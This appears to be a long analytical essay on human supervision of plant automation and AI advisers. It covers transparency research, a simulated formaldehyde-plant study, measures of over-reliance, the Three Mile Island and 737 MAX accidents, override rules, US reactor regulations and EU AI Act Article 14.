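Transparency means displaying what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three experiments with licensed crews on a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, they made local automation visible, including interlocks, controllers, limitation systems and protections. In the third, a program took over the plant and carried out procedures, and separate displays represented it as an agent. Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in the first two experiments but not in the third.

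Local automation is easy to explain on a screen. If an interlock holds the stirred tank's feed valve shut because the stirrer has stopped, an operator may waste several minutes looking for a fault in the valve. A symbol beside the valve can show that the interlock is holding it shut and why. A program that carries out a procedure is harder to follow. The operator has to know which step it has reached, what it is waiting for and whether the step still suits the state of the plant. A display can list all this, but the crew then has more to read and still has to compare it with the plant.

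The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the way the crew saw it, so it doesn't show which change removed the benefit. Better displays for AI agents might still work. But AI agents are more like the procedure program than an interlock, because they take a series of actions towards a goal, and the crew may have no written procedure to compare a learned agent's actions with. The two successful experiments are therefore poor evidence that an explanatory panel will help a crew supervise an AI agent.

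Much of the research on agents follows a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT), which came from military research. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. In the stirred tank, they might look like this:

| Level | What the agent displays | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals and proposed action | "Cut the feed by 10% to stop the temperature rising" |
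| 2 | Its reasoning | "Cooling flow is lower than the valve position implies" |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | "Peak of 166 °C, probably between 163 and 169 °C" |

The evidence for the model was weak when Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed it in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Performance improved only sometimes as the level of transparency increased. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on trust were strong in some experiments but limited to part of the data in another. Three of the five publications reported no results for situation awareness, although the model is named after it. One of the others found small effects, and the other found none. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, so information from one level appeared at another,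 and all the applications were military decision aids.

These experiments have another limitation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports that every study in its sample added information cumulatively as transparency increased. If people do best at level 3, which adds a forecast, the forecast itself may have helped, or they may have needed more information of any kind.

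Later evidence is more favourable to transparency, but it also suggests that transparency can make people depend more on the automation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions in a simplified ship simulation. Participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used were more likely to follow its advice, and they performed better. The same paper summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also increased speed, situation awareness and dependence on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice* notes that transparency usually helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but that some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing.

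Greater reliance on an automated adviser can be worthwhile, even if operators also accept more wrong advice. Suppose the adviser is right 90 times in 100, and a clearer display raises operators' acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50%. For every 100 recommendations, they accept nine more right ones and one more wrong one. The change is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one. In a plant it could easily do so, for example if ignoring right advice wastes some steam but accepting wrong advice closes a cooling valve.

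Letting operators choose how much the automation shows them does not solve the problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed level.

The word "transparent" can mislead. Skraaning and colleagues point out that in fields such as computer networking it describes technology so smooth that users don't notice it, so a supplier could promise transparent automation and deliver the opposite of what a plant wanted. As a warning, they cite the 737 MAX, whose flight-control program Boeing deliberately designed to work unseen. They suggest reviving an older word, "apparency", for automation whose workings people can see.

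### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The most detailed test of AI advice in a process plant used a simulated control room for making formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two papers report the main results: Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, and Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. One group of 23 participants had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. A second group of 25 had these and a box with AI recommendations. (Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47, although their groups also add up to 48.)

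Two models produced the advice. The first, a dynamic influence diagram, links plant readings to possible faults through probabilities, which the researchers based mainly on the physical equations of the process. It looks several time steps ahead and can identify a fault before an alarm sounds. For each possible action *a*, it calculates an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings),

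where *h* is a possible fault and U scores the result of taking that action if the fault is real. Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank seems to be falling, with an 80% chance that the nitrogen controller has failed and a 20% chance that the pressure sensor is wrong. Adding nitrogen by hand might score 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, which gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Waiting might score 0 and 100, which gives 20. The model would recommend adding nitrogen.

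The system then showed only the necessary steps of the procedure. If a step needed an exact setting, a reinforcement-learning model trained for that fault calculated one. The box showed this number only if it fell inside the diagram's own, coarser range for the setting. Otherwise, participants saw the range. They pressed a button to acknowledge the advice and carried out the action themselves.

Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and participants had to slow a pump while the backup started. In the third, a temperature controller failed and the first remedy didn't work, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault.

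| Measure | Participants with AI advice, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Speed of response | Faster in the first two scenarios; no significant difference in the third |
| Consequences for the plant | About the same |
| Workload | Less frustration; no significant difference in the overall score |
| Awareness, from questions during the scenario | Lower |
| Awareness, from self-ratings afterwards | No significant difference |

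Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness fell because participants relied too much on the AI's advice. In their view, participants who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. Eye tracking fits this explanation, since the AI group looked mostly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. But participants who had more alarms also tended to score higher on the awareness questions, and the AI group had fewer alarms. Part of the difference in scores may therefore reflect how much was happening rather than how well people followed it. Abbas and colleagues report increased awareness in their abstract but lower awareness in their discussion.

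Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the advice when they are short of time and ordinary procedures otherwise. This is a sensible way to keep people thinking, but the experiment only partly supports it. The advice saved no significant time in the third scenario, when several alarms arrived together and help should have mattered most. Abbas and colleagues report that participants in this scenario found it hard to follow the recommended settings precisely.

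The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, not operators. This matters more than usual because experience may change how people use advice. Among the few participants whose habits the researchers examined closely, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those who knew it least followed the AI.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended setting as the best one and measured how far each participant departed from it. Participants who stayed closer to it recovered the plant faster and scored higher on awareness, which is encouraging when the advice is right. But the experiment didn't test wrong advice, and its measure of departure would have penalized a participant who spotted a bad recommendation and ignored it. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much.

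The group's later work has focused on detecting the operator's state. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed 41 of the participants and found that pupils were about 5–9% smaller in the AI group during critical alarms. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. Smaller pupils suggest less mental effort, which the researchers count as a benefit, but less effort could equally mean that participants had stopped working the problem out for themselves.

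*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the earlier paper, reports a model that used records of the plant, the alarms and people's actions to predict with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studies whether data on operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms. A supervisor could use such predictions to see when an operator needs help, but they don't keep operators engaged.

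### Measuring over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often operators accept it, separately from how often they accept right advice. Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations in a simulator, 90 right and 10 wrong, and take the correct action whenever they reject a wrong one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 86 (96%) | 83 (92%) |
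| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 9 (90%) | 2 (20%) |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 95 | 85 |
| Correct final actions (of 100) | 87 | 91 |

Operator A accepts nearly all advice, right or wrong, while operator B accepts slightly less of the right advice but catches most of the errors. A looks better if the researchers count only right advice, so they also need to look at the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, which is 6 percentage points for A and 72 for B.

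*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests that researchers use for excessive reliance. One is whether people accept advice more often than it is right. A accepted 95% of the recommendations when only 90% were right, and so fails, while B passes. But an operator who accepted 80 right recommendations and all 10 wrong ones would also pass, because the acceptance rate would be exactly 90%. Another test is whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Even A passes this one, so it is too lenient for a plant.

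The third test requires knowing what people would have done without the advice. To find out, both operators could write down a diagnosis before they see each recommendation.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice | 7 of 8 (88%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Gave up a wrong diagnosis for right advice | 17 of 20 (85%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Reliance is excessive on this test if the first rate is higher than the second. A fails narrowly and B passes easily. This test is the most informative of the three because it separates errors that the advice caused from errors the operator would have made anyway.

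Ten wrong recommendations are too few to measure how often one operator accepts bad advice. If an operator accepts two of the ten, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. Adding more wrong recommendations makes the estimate more precise, but operators who see many errors will soon trust the adviser less than they would in the plant. It is better to give many operators one or two wrong recommendations each and pool the results.

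Researchers should also record whether operators check the machine's recommendations before accepting them. An operator who compares a recommendation with two independent readings and one who accepts it at a glance will act identically when the advice is right, but the second has no protection when it is wrong. Eye tracking and records of which screens operators open can show who is checking, although a person can look at a reading without thinking about it.

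### Why self-reported trust is a poor substitute

Asking operators how far they trust a system is much easier, but their answers don't show whether that trust is justified. Operators A and B might both rate their trust in the adviser at five out of seven, since it is right nine times in ten. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who trusted the AI reacted faster. The AI's advice was good throughout, so trust could only help them, and the experiment didn't test how they would have handled a mistake by the AI.

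People also judge a system partly by how easy it is to use. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters, using the same simulated factory data for both. The chatbot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. The participants were 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, not control-room operators. Each used one interface for three tasks, which became harder as they required combining more information.

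| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Seconds: chatbot | Seconds: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

The chatbot saved time over the dashboard only on the easiest of the three tasks. The time differences on the other two could have been due to chance, and neither group was more accurate overall. Chatbot users reported less mental workload on every task, but the reduction on the hardest task was less than half that on the easiest, and their answers on the hardest task were no better than those of dashboard users. Lower reported workload is therefore weak evidence that a system leads to better decisions.

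Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot presents information one piece at a time, so users have to remember earlier answers, while a dashboard keeps several readings in view. A better language model would not remove this difference. They recommend combining the two, with quick answers from the chatbot and charts to check them against. In a control room, this would mean showing each diagnosis next to the readings it is based on. But all participants did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change, and none of them had to control a changing process.

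The managers also rated how likely they would be to act on the information. They were no more willing to rely on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone, but they were more willing to rely on it after checking with another tool. These ratings measure intentions, not behavior. A manager who plans to check may not do so when alarms sound at night, so finding out whether managers check requires a record of what they actually do.

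### Habits and training that keep people thinking

Displays make it easier to check the automation, but other mechanisms try to make people want to check it or keep them able to. The main evidence for them comes from outside plant control rooms:

| Mechanism | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own diagnosis first | Online volunteers choosing meals | Less over-reliance, but people disliked the designs that helped most |
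| Showing uncertainty | Volunteers in a laboratory task | People used the information, with no overall benefit |
| Scheduled manual operation | Non-professionals in a flight simulation | Better monitoring afterwards |
| Practice with automation failures | Volunteers on a simulated process | More thorough checking |
| Useful work between interventions | None | An inference from what keeps knowledge fresh |

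*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment with volunteers choosing meals. Several designs made them think before using AI advice, for example by having them decide first or wait for the recommendation. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the advice did. In a plant, an operator might have to enter a likely cause, such as "blocked cooling pipe", before the software shows its own. That entry would also give researchers the unaided diagnosis they need for the third test of over-reliance.

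Requiring operators to make their own diagnosis before they see the machine's advice takes time. If a takeover leaves four spare minutes, a one-minute delay uses a quarter of them. A designer could require this step for slow faults and skip it for urgent ones. Operators may also become attached to their first diagnosis and reject advice that would have corrected it, so a trial should count how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

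Automation can show its uncertainty to help operators decide when to check its advice. In the laboratory task, participants who saw this information did no better overall than those who did not. They accepted less advice when the automation reported low confidence, rejecting more wrong recommendations but also more right ones. They also took longer and reported more workload. The stated confidence also has to be accurate, so that nine in ten recommendations marked "90% certain" turn out to be right. A learned model may lose this accuracy outside its training data, where the operator most needs a warning.

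Practising with wrong advice is a more direct remedy. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate over-reliance. The task is closer to plant work than choosing meals is, and unlike the formaldehyde study, the experiment included false diagnoses.

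Nuclear crews already train for plant faults in simulators, so a plant could add faults in the automation's advice at little cost. The exercises should include a program that keeps running on a false reading as well as one that stops. Trainers must also decide how often the advice should be wrong. If it is wrong in every exercise, crews will learn to expect errors during simulator training but may still not expect them on shift.

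Scheduled manual operation keeps skills in use and, judging by the flight-simulation result described earlier, may also make people better monitors. Suppose that five crews at Yokkaichi each ran the distillation column by hand for an hour a week. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, each crew would make about 200 adjustments a year. The column would be under manual control 3% of the time and, if the AI does use 40% less steam, would need about 2% more steam overall than under the AI alone.

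That is a small drawback for a slow column. Manual operation would be harder to justify for a fast process in which a clumsy adjustment could trip the plant, and a simulator would be safer there. Running the plant manually on a normal day also gives no practice in diagnosing faults, so it can supplement failure training but can't replace it.

Useful work between interventions has the least evidence behind it. Unrelated paperwork would take attention away from the plant, even if it kept the operator awake, and Bainbridge's example of logging readings shows that even related work can become mechanical. A better task would be making predictions. Every half hour, the operator of the stirred tank could write down the temperature and cooling-valve position they expect 30 minutes later, then compare them with the actual values. If the valve had opened much further than expected, the operator would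 have reason to suspect a clogging pipe while the temperature was still on target. The size of the prediction errors would also show how well the operator was following the process. A plant could test the idea by comparing crews who make such predictions with crews who only watch.

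## Who decides when the operator and the automation disagree

Engaged operators will sometimes conclude that the automation is wrong, so designers have to decide in advance whose command the equipment will follow. Past accidents seem to support opposite answers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back automatic cooling that the reactor needed. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system acting on a false reading repeatedly counteracted the pilots. This section uses an aviation example because no plant accident shows that kind of conflict as clearly.

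### Three Mile Island

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators had stopped at about 04:00 on 28 March. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened after three seconds, and the reactor shut down automatically after eight. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. An indicator light went out, which the crew took to mean that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

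Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered the emergency injection pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. No instrument measured how much water the reactor held, so the crew judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to control the pressure in the cooling loop. That level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam they could lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the crew stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

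The level reading was accurate but misleading. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water rose towards the leak while the reactor was losing water. The temperature and pressure readings together could have revealed this. The water leaving the reactor was at about 305 °C, and water at that temperature boils below about 92 bar. The pressure fell below that level within about six minutes, but nothing on the control panel compared the two readings. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society counts the lack of indicators for coolant inventory and valve position among the plant's major design failures.

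The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived. By then the reactor had lost over a third of its coolant, and about half of the core eventually melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on.

Operators should eventually be able to stop emergency cooling, because cold water can crack a hot reactor vessel that is still under high pressure. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, a dropped light bulb shorted out some of the instruments. The reactor cooled by about 165 °C in little more than an hour, while injection pumps kept the pressure high.

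### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. Skraaning and colleagues explain that this made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving from older 737s.

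MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Each time, the captain raised it with the electric trim switches on his control column, which also move the stabiliser. But MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switches if the false reading persisted. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

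Pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. A different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They used the switches, adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the cut-out switches. According to Ethiopia's 2022 final report, they then couldn't turn the hand wheel, because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the report gave too little weight to how the crew had managed speed and trim.

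Always letting the operator's command prevail would have allowed the mistake at Three Mile Island, while always letting the automation's command prevail would have taken away the switches the crew used to save the earlier Lion Air flight. In both cases, the side that prevailed relied on one misleading indication that was not compared with other available readings. The aircraft, for example, had a second, working sensor on the other side of the nose.

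### Comparing the harm from each mistake

Suppose that an operator wants to stop an automatic action, and that *p* is the chance that the operator is right. Stopping it is the better choice if

*p* × (harm if a wrong action continues) > (1 − *p*) × (harm if a right action stops).

At Three Mile Island, twenty more minutes of unnecessary injection might have made a mess and kept the plant offline for a while, but stopping necessary injection destroyed the reactor. If the second harm is 1,000 times the first, stopping injection is justified only if the operator is more than 99.9% likely to be right that it is unnecessary. The comparison goes the other way for MCAS, because stopping it when it was needed would have left pilots with an aircraft somewhat easier to stall, while letting it continue when it was wrong caused two crashes.

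The value of *p* depends on both the operator's skill and how often the automation acts needlessly. Suppose that operators try to stop 90% of needless actions and 5% of necessary ones. If 1 action in 100 is needless, then out of 1,000 actions they will try to stop 9 needless ones and about 50 necessary ones, so only about 15% of their interventions will be right. If half of the actions are needless, about 95% of the same operators' interventions will be right. A plant whose automation often acts needlessly therefore has more reason to let operators intervene, although it would be better to reduce the needless actions.

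### Four override rules

Designers can choose a different rule for each automatic function.

| Rule | Time before harm | Can the action be undone? | Sensors | Who is likelier to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Many minutes or hours | Yes, at little cost | Automation relies on few sensors | The automation |
| Confirmation or a second person | Several minutes | Only with difficulty | The second person can check a different reading | Unclear |
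| Override after a delay or once stated conditions hold | Minutes, if a needed action stops early | Stopping too soon causes lasting damage; continuing for a while does not | A separate measurement can test the condition | The operator, at first |
| No override | Seconds | Damage is permanent; a needless action is cheap | Several independent sensors | The operator, almost always |

In the stirred tank, operators should be able to overrule the AI controller's feed rate freely, since the process is slow and they can easily restore the old rate. A second person should approve any temporary bypass of a temperature sensor. Nobody in the control room should be able to keep the feed open above 180 °C. Emergency cooling should start without anyone's consent, and operators should be able to stop it only once the temperature has fallen and the remaining liquid has reacted.

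The NRC imposed a rule of this kind on owners of similar reactors in April 1979, within days of the Three Mile Island accident. Operators had to keep the injection pumps running until either the low-pressure pumps had taken over and run steadily for 20 minutes, or injection had lasted 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling throughout the loops. If they stopped the pumps and couldn't maintain that margin, they had to restart them. A later bulletin limited how far and how long the injection could cool the reactor, to protect the vessel. The original rule would have barred the Three Mile Island crew from cutting the flow after two and a half minutes, whatever the pressuriser level.

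This was an instruction to crews, not a physical lock, so a crew could still disobey it. A lock would be more reliable if the temperature and pressure instruments worked, but if they failed, it could keep the pumps running long after they were needed. Designers who choose a lock therefore need a slower way to override it, such as a key held by the shift supervisor.

A second person adds much less protection if both people look at the same reading. If each misjudges one situation in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But if their errors have the same cause, such as a faulty light, the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in ten. At Three Mile Island, a newcomer prompted the crew to stop the leak, and on the earlier Lion Air flight, an extra pilot was in the cockpit. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that the second person should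 look at the evidence before hearing the first person's explanation.

Designers also have to decide how long an override lasts. In practice, a pilot's correction to MCAS expired five seconds after the pilot released the switches, so the crew had to keep repeating it. If an operator stops an automatic action in a plant, it should stay stopped until the operator restores it or a different, clearly announced condition requires it. Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares readings from both sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each high-angle event, and limits it so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

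### What US reactor rules settle

The main US rules on who operates a reactor are in section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses*, which applies to plants licensed under the older system. Only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. A licensed operator must always be at the controls, and while a power reactor is running, a senior operator must also be in the control room. A site with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. No one may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls.

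The eCFR defines "controls" as equipment that directly affects reactivity or power level, a definition that doesn't clearly cover emergency cooling pumps. These rules govern which people may act, but not whether an operator's command or an automatic one should prevail.

IEEE 603, a technical standard that the NRC's rules incorporate, requires a safety system's protective action to run to completion once it starts. Returning the system to normal must then take a deliberate operator action. The standard still allows designers to provide for deliberate intervention before the protective action is complete. The NRC planned to adopt the 2018 edition on 30 October 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

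Since 1983, section 50.54 has also allowed emergency departures from the licence, as Part 53 does, when staff must act at once to protect the public and see no adequate way to do so within the licence. When the NRC proposed this provision in 1982, its rules did not permit departures from licence conditions "under any circumstances". A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. According to the NRC notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, this is the minimum rank, and someone with greater authority may decide instead.

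This provision can give a crew legal permission to break a licence condition to restore cooling, but it gives them no physical means of overriding an interlock that is holding a valve shut. It also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. A senior operator with the indications the crew had at Three Mile Island could sincerely have concluded that the pumps were endangering the plant.

The NRC is revising its reactor rules again. The main changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff but nothing on emergency departures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected the final rule by 31 March 2027.

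### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals more directly with disagreement, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

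Those last words matter most for a plant. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches were effectively a stop button. They stopped MCAS, but on the Ethiopian flight they left the stabiliser in a dangerous position that the pilots could not correct by hand. A stop button on the stirred tank's AI controller would be no better if it froze the feed and cooling valves in their current positions.

The words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 leave room for a fast shutdown that nobody can cancel, especially as the article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not cover a conventional trip that compares a measurement with a fixed limit, because it does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

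The EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's explanatory text describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property without being necessary for the system to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A learned program that detects dangerous conditions at a power station would probably qualify. An AI controller that chooses settings to save steam is harder to classify, because its purpose is production, even though its failure could put people at risk.

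Chemical works and refineries are not on that list unless they also supply one of the listed services. AI used there can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess. Similar AI controllers could therefore be subject to different requirements because one runs a power station and the other a distillation column.

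The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Because plants keep control equipment for decades, some AI controllers may run for years without having to meet Article 14.

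### Answerable but unable to act

It is fair to hold operators responsible for a decision only if they have enough time to make it, enough information to make it well and the authority to carry it out. The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority to stop the pumps and more than two hours to reconsider, but their panel displayed misleading readings. The Lion Air pilots had seconds between nose-down movements, and nobody had told them that MCAS existed. During the first weeks of AI control at Yokkaichi, the operators had plenty of time but didn't know whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

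In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the Kemeny commission found that the operators had acted wrongly but also blamed their training, their procedures, the control room and the companies that had failed to learn from earlier events. In one such event, in 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also cut back emergency injection after a relief valve stuck open. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that this could be dangerous at higher power, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

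US reactor operators are personally answerable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, section 55.53, makes each operator's licence non-transferable, limits it to specified controls at a named plant, and requires the holder to obey all the NRC's rules. Holding operators personally responsible is reasonable when they ignore a clear procedure, but less reasonable when they supervise an AI controller whose reasons the display does not show, even if they have signed an approval screen.

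The EU AI Act deals with part of this problem. Article 14 covers information, and Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, so a plant could train its operators well and authorise them to override the AI, but still give them only ten seconds to do it.

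The time calculation used for takeovers is also a practical test of who decides. If operators need 11 minutes to understand a situation and respond, and the automation leaves them four, the plant should not hold them responsible for failing to stop it. The designer and the owner gave the automation the final say when they approved the system, and the record of that decision should name them.

Designers may also prefer a human override because it makes a difficult function easier to approve. Skraaning and colleagues note that Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system to avoid extra certification. They warn nuclear regulators to watch for designers who care more about what automation does than whether operators understand it. A regulator could ask for simulator trials that prove crews can recognise when to use each override the safety case relies on.

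### Replies from supporters of hard limits

Supporters of hard automatic limits can reply that the 737 MAX was badly engineered and doesn't represent the limits they want. Plant protection systems often have four separate channels and act when any two agree. If each channel has a 1% chance of reading falsely high when called on, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least two do is about 0.06%. The 737 MAX's MCAS software relied on a single sensor, so the same fault rate would give it a 1% chance of acting on a false reading. MCAS also kept moving a control surface in response to a false reading, whereas a plant trip makes one move to a preset position.

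This is a good reply where faults are independent and that position is safe. Extra sensors of the same kind would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because the pressuriser was in fact filling and every level gauge would have shown it. The crew needed a different kind of measurement. Since the accident, US rules have required direct indication of relief-valve position and instruments that reveal inadequate core cooling, such as meters showing how close the coolant is to boiling.

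Supporters of hard limits also point out that people who can bypass a safeguard sometimes do so for convenience. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators blocked several automatic trips to complete a test. A hard limit would have prevented them from doing so. But a 1992 review by the IAEA's international safety group put more weight on the reactor's design than earlier accounts had. Because of the way the control rods were built, inserting them for an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power. Removing the operator's override is safe only if engineers have shown that the automatic action is safe in every condition the plant can reach.

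The best argument for automatic limits that operators can't override is speed. If a stirred tank will burst in 20 seconds, an operator can't investigate whether the sensors are right, and an unnecessary trip wastes at most a batch of product. The argument weakens as the available time grows. After half an hour, the crew may have phoned a field operator, checked a local gauge and learned something that no sensor connected to the automation can detect. It may then be wrong to keep them from overriding the limit, even if it was right at the start.

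### Evidence that would decide between the rules

Plants could determine *p* for each function by recording, for every automatic safety action, whether it was needed, whether anyone tried to stop it, how long the attempt took and whether the operator or the automation was right. They would also have to record cases in which operators should have intervened but did not. Accident reports can't supply *p* because they leave out the many times an operator stopped an unneeded action and nothing happened.

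Simulator trials could compare the rules. Licensed crews would face both necessary and needless automatic actions, and some indications would be deliberately misleading. Researchers would measure how often crews stopped a necessary action under each rule and how much the rule delayed them in stopping a needless one. Suppose crews wrongly stop 10% of necessary actions when they can override freely, and 2% when they can override only if the coolant is well below boiling. With one trial per crew, researchers would need about 140 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries have that many crews available, so several would have to pool their results.

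Free override would be defensible for more functions if crews rarely stopped a necessary action, even when an indication misled them. If they often did, and allowing override only under a stated condition prevented most of these errors without much delay, designers should prefer conditional override. Hard limits would deserve a larger role if tests on the real equipment showed that false trips were rare and harmless. Those tests should include faults that affect several sensors at once, such as the same calibration error on every channel.
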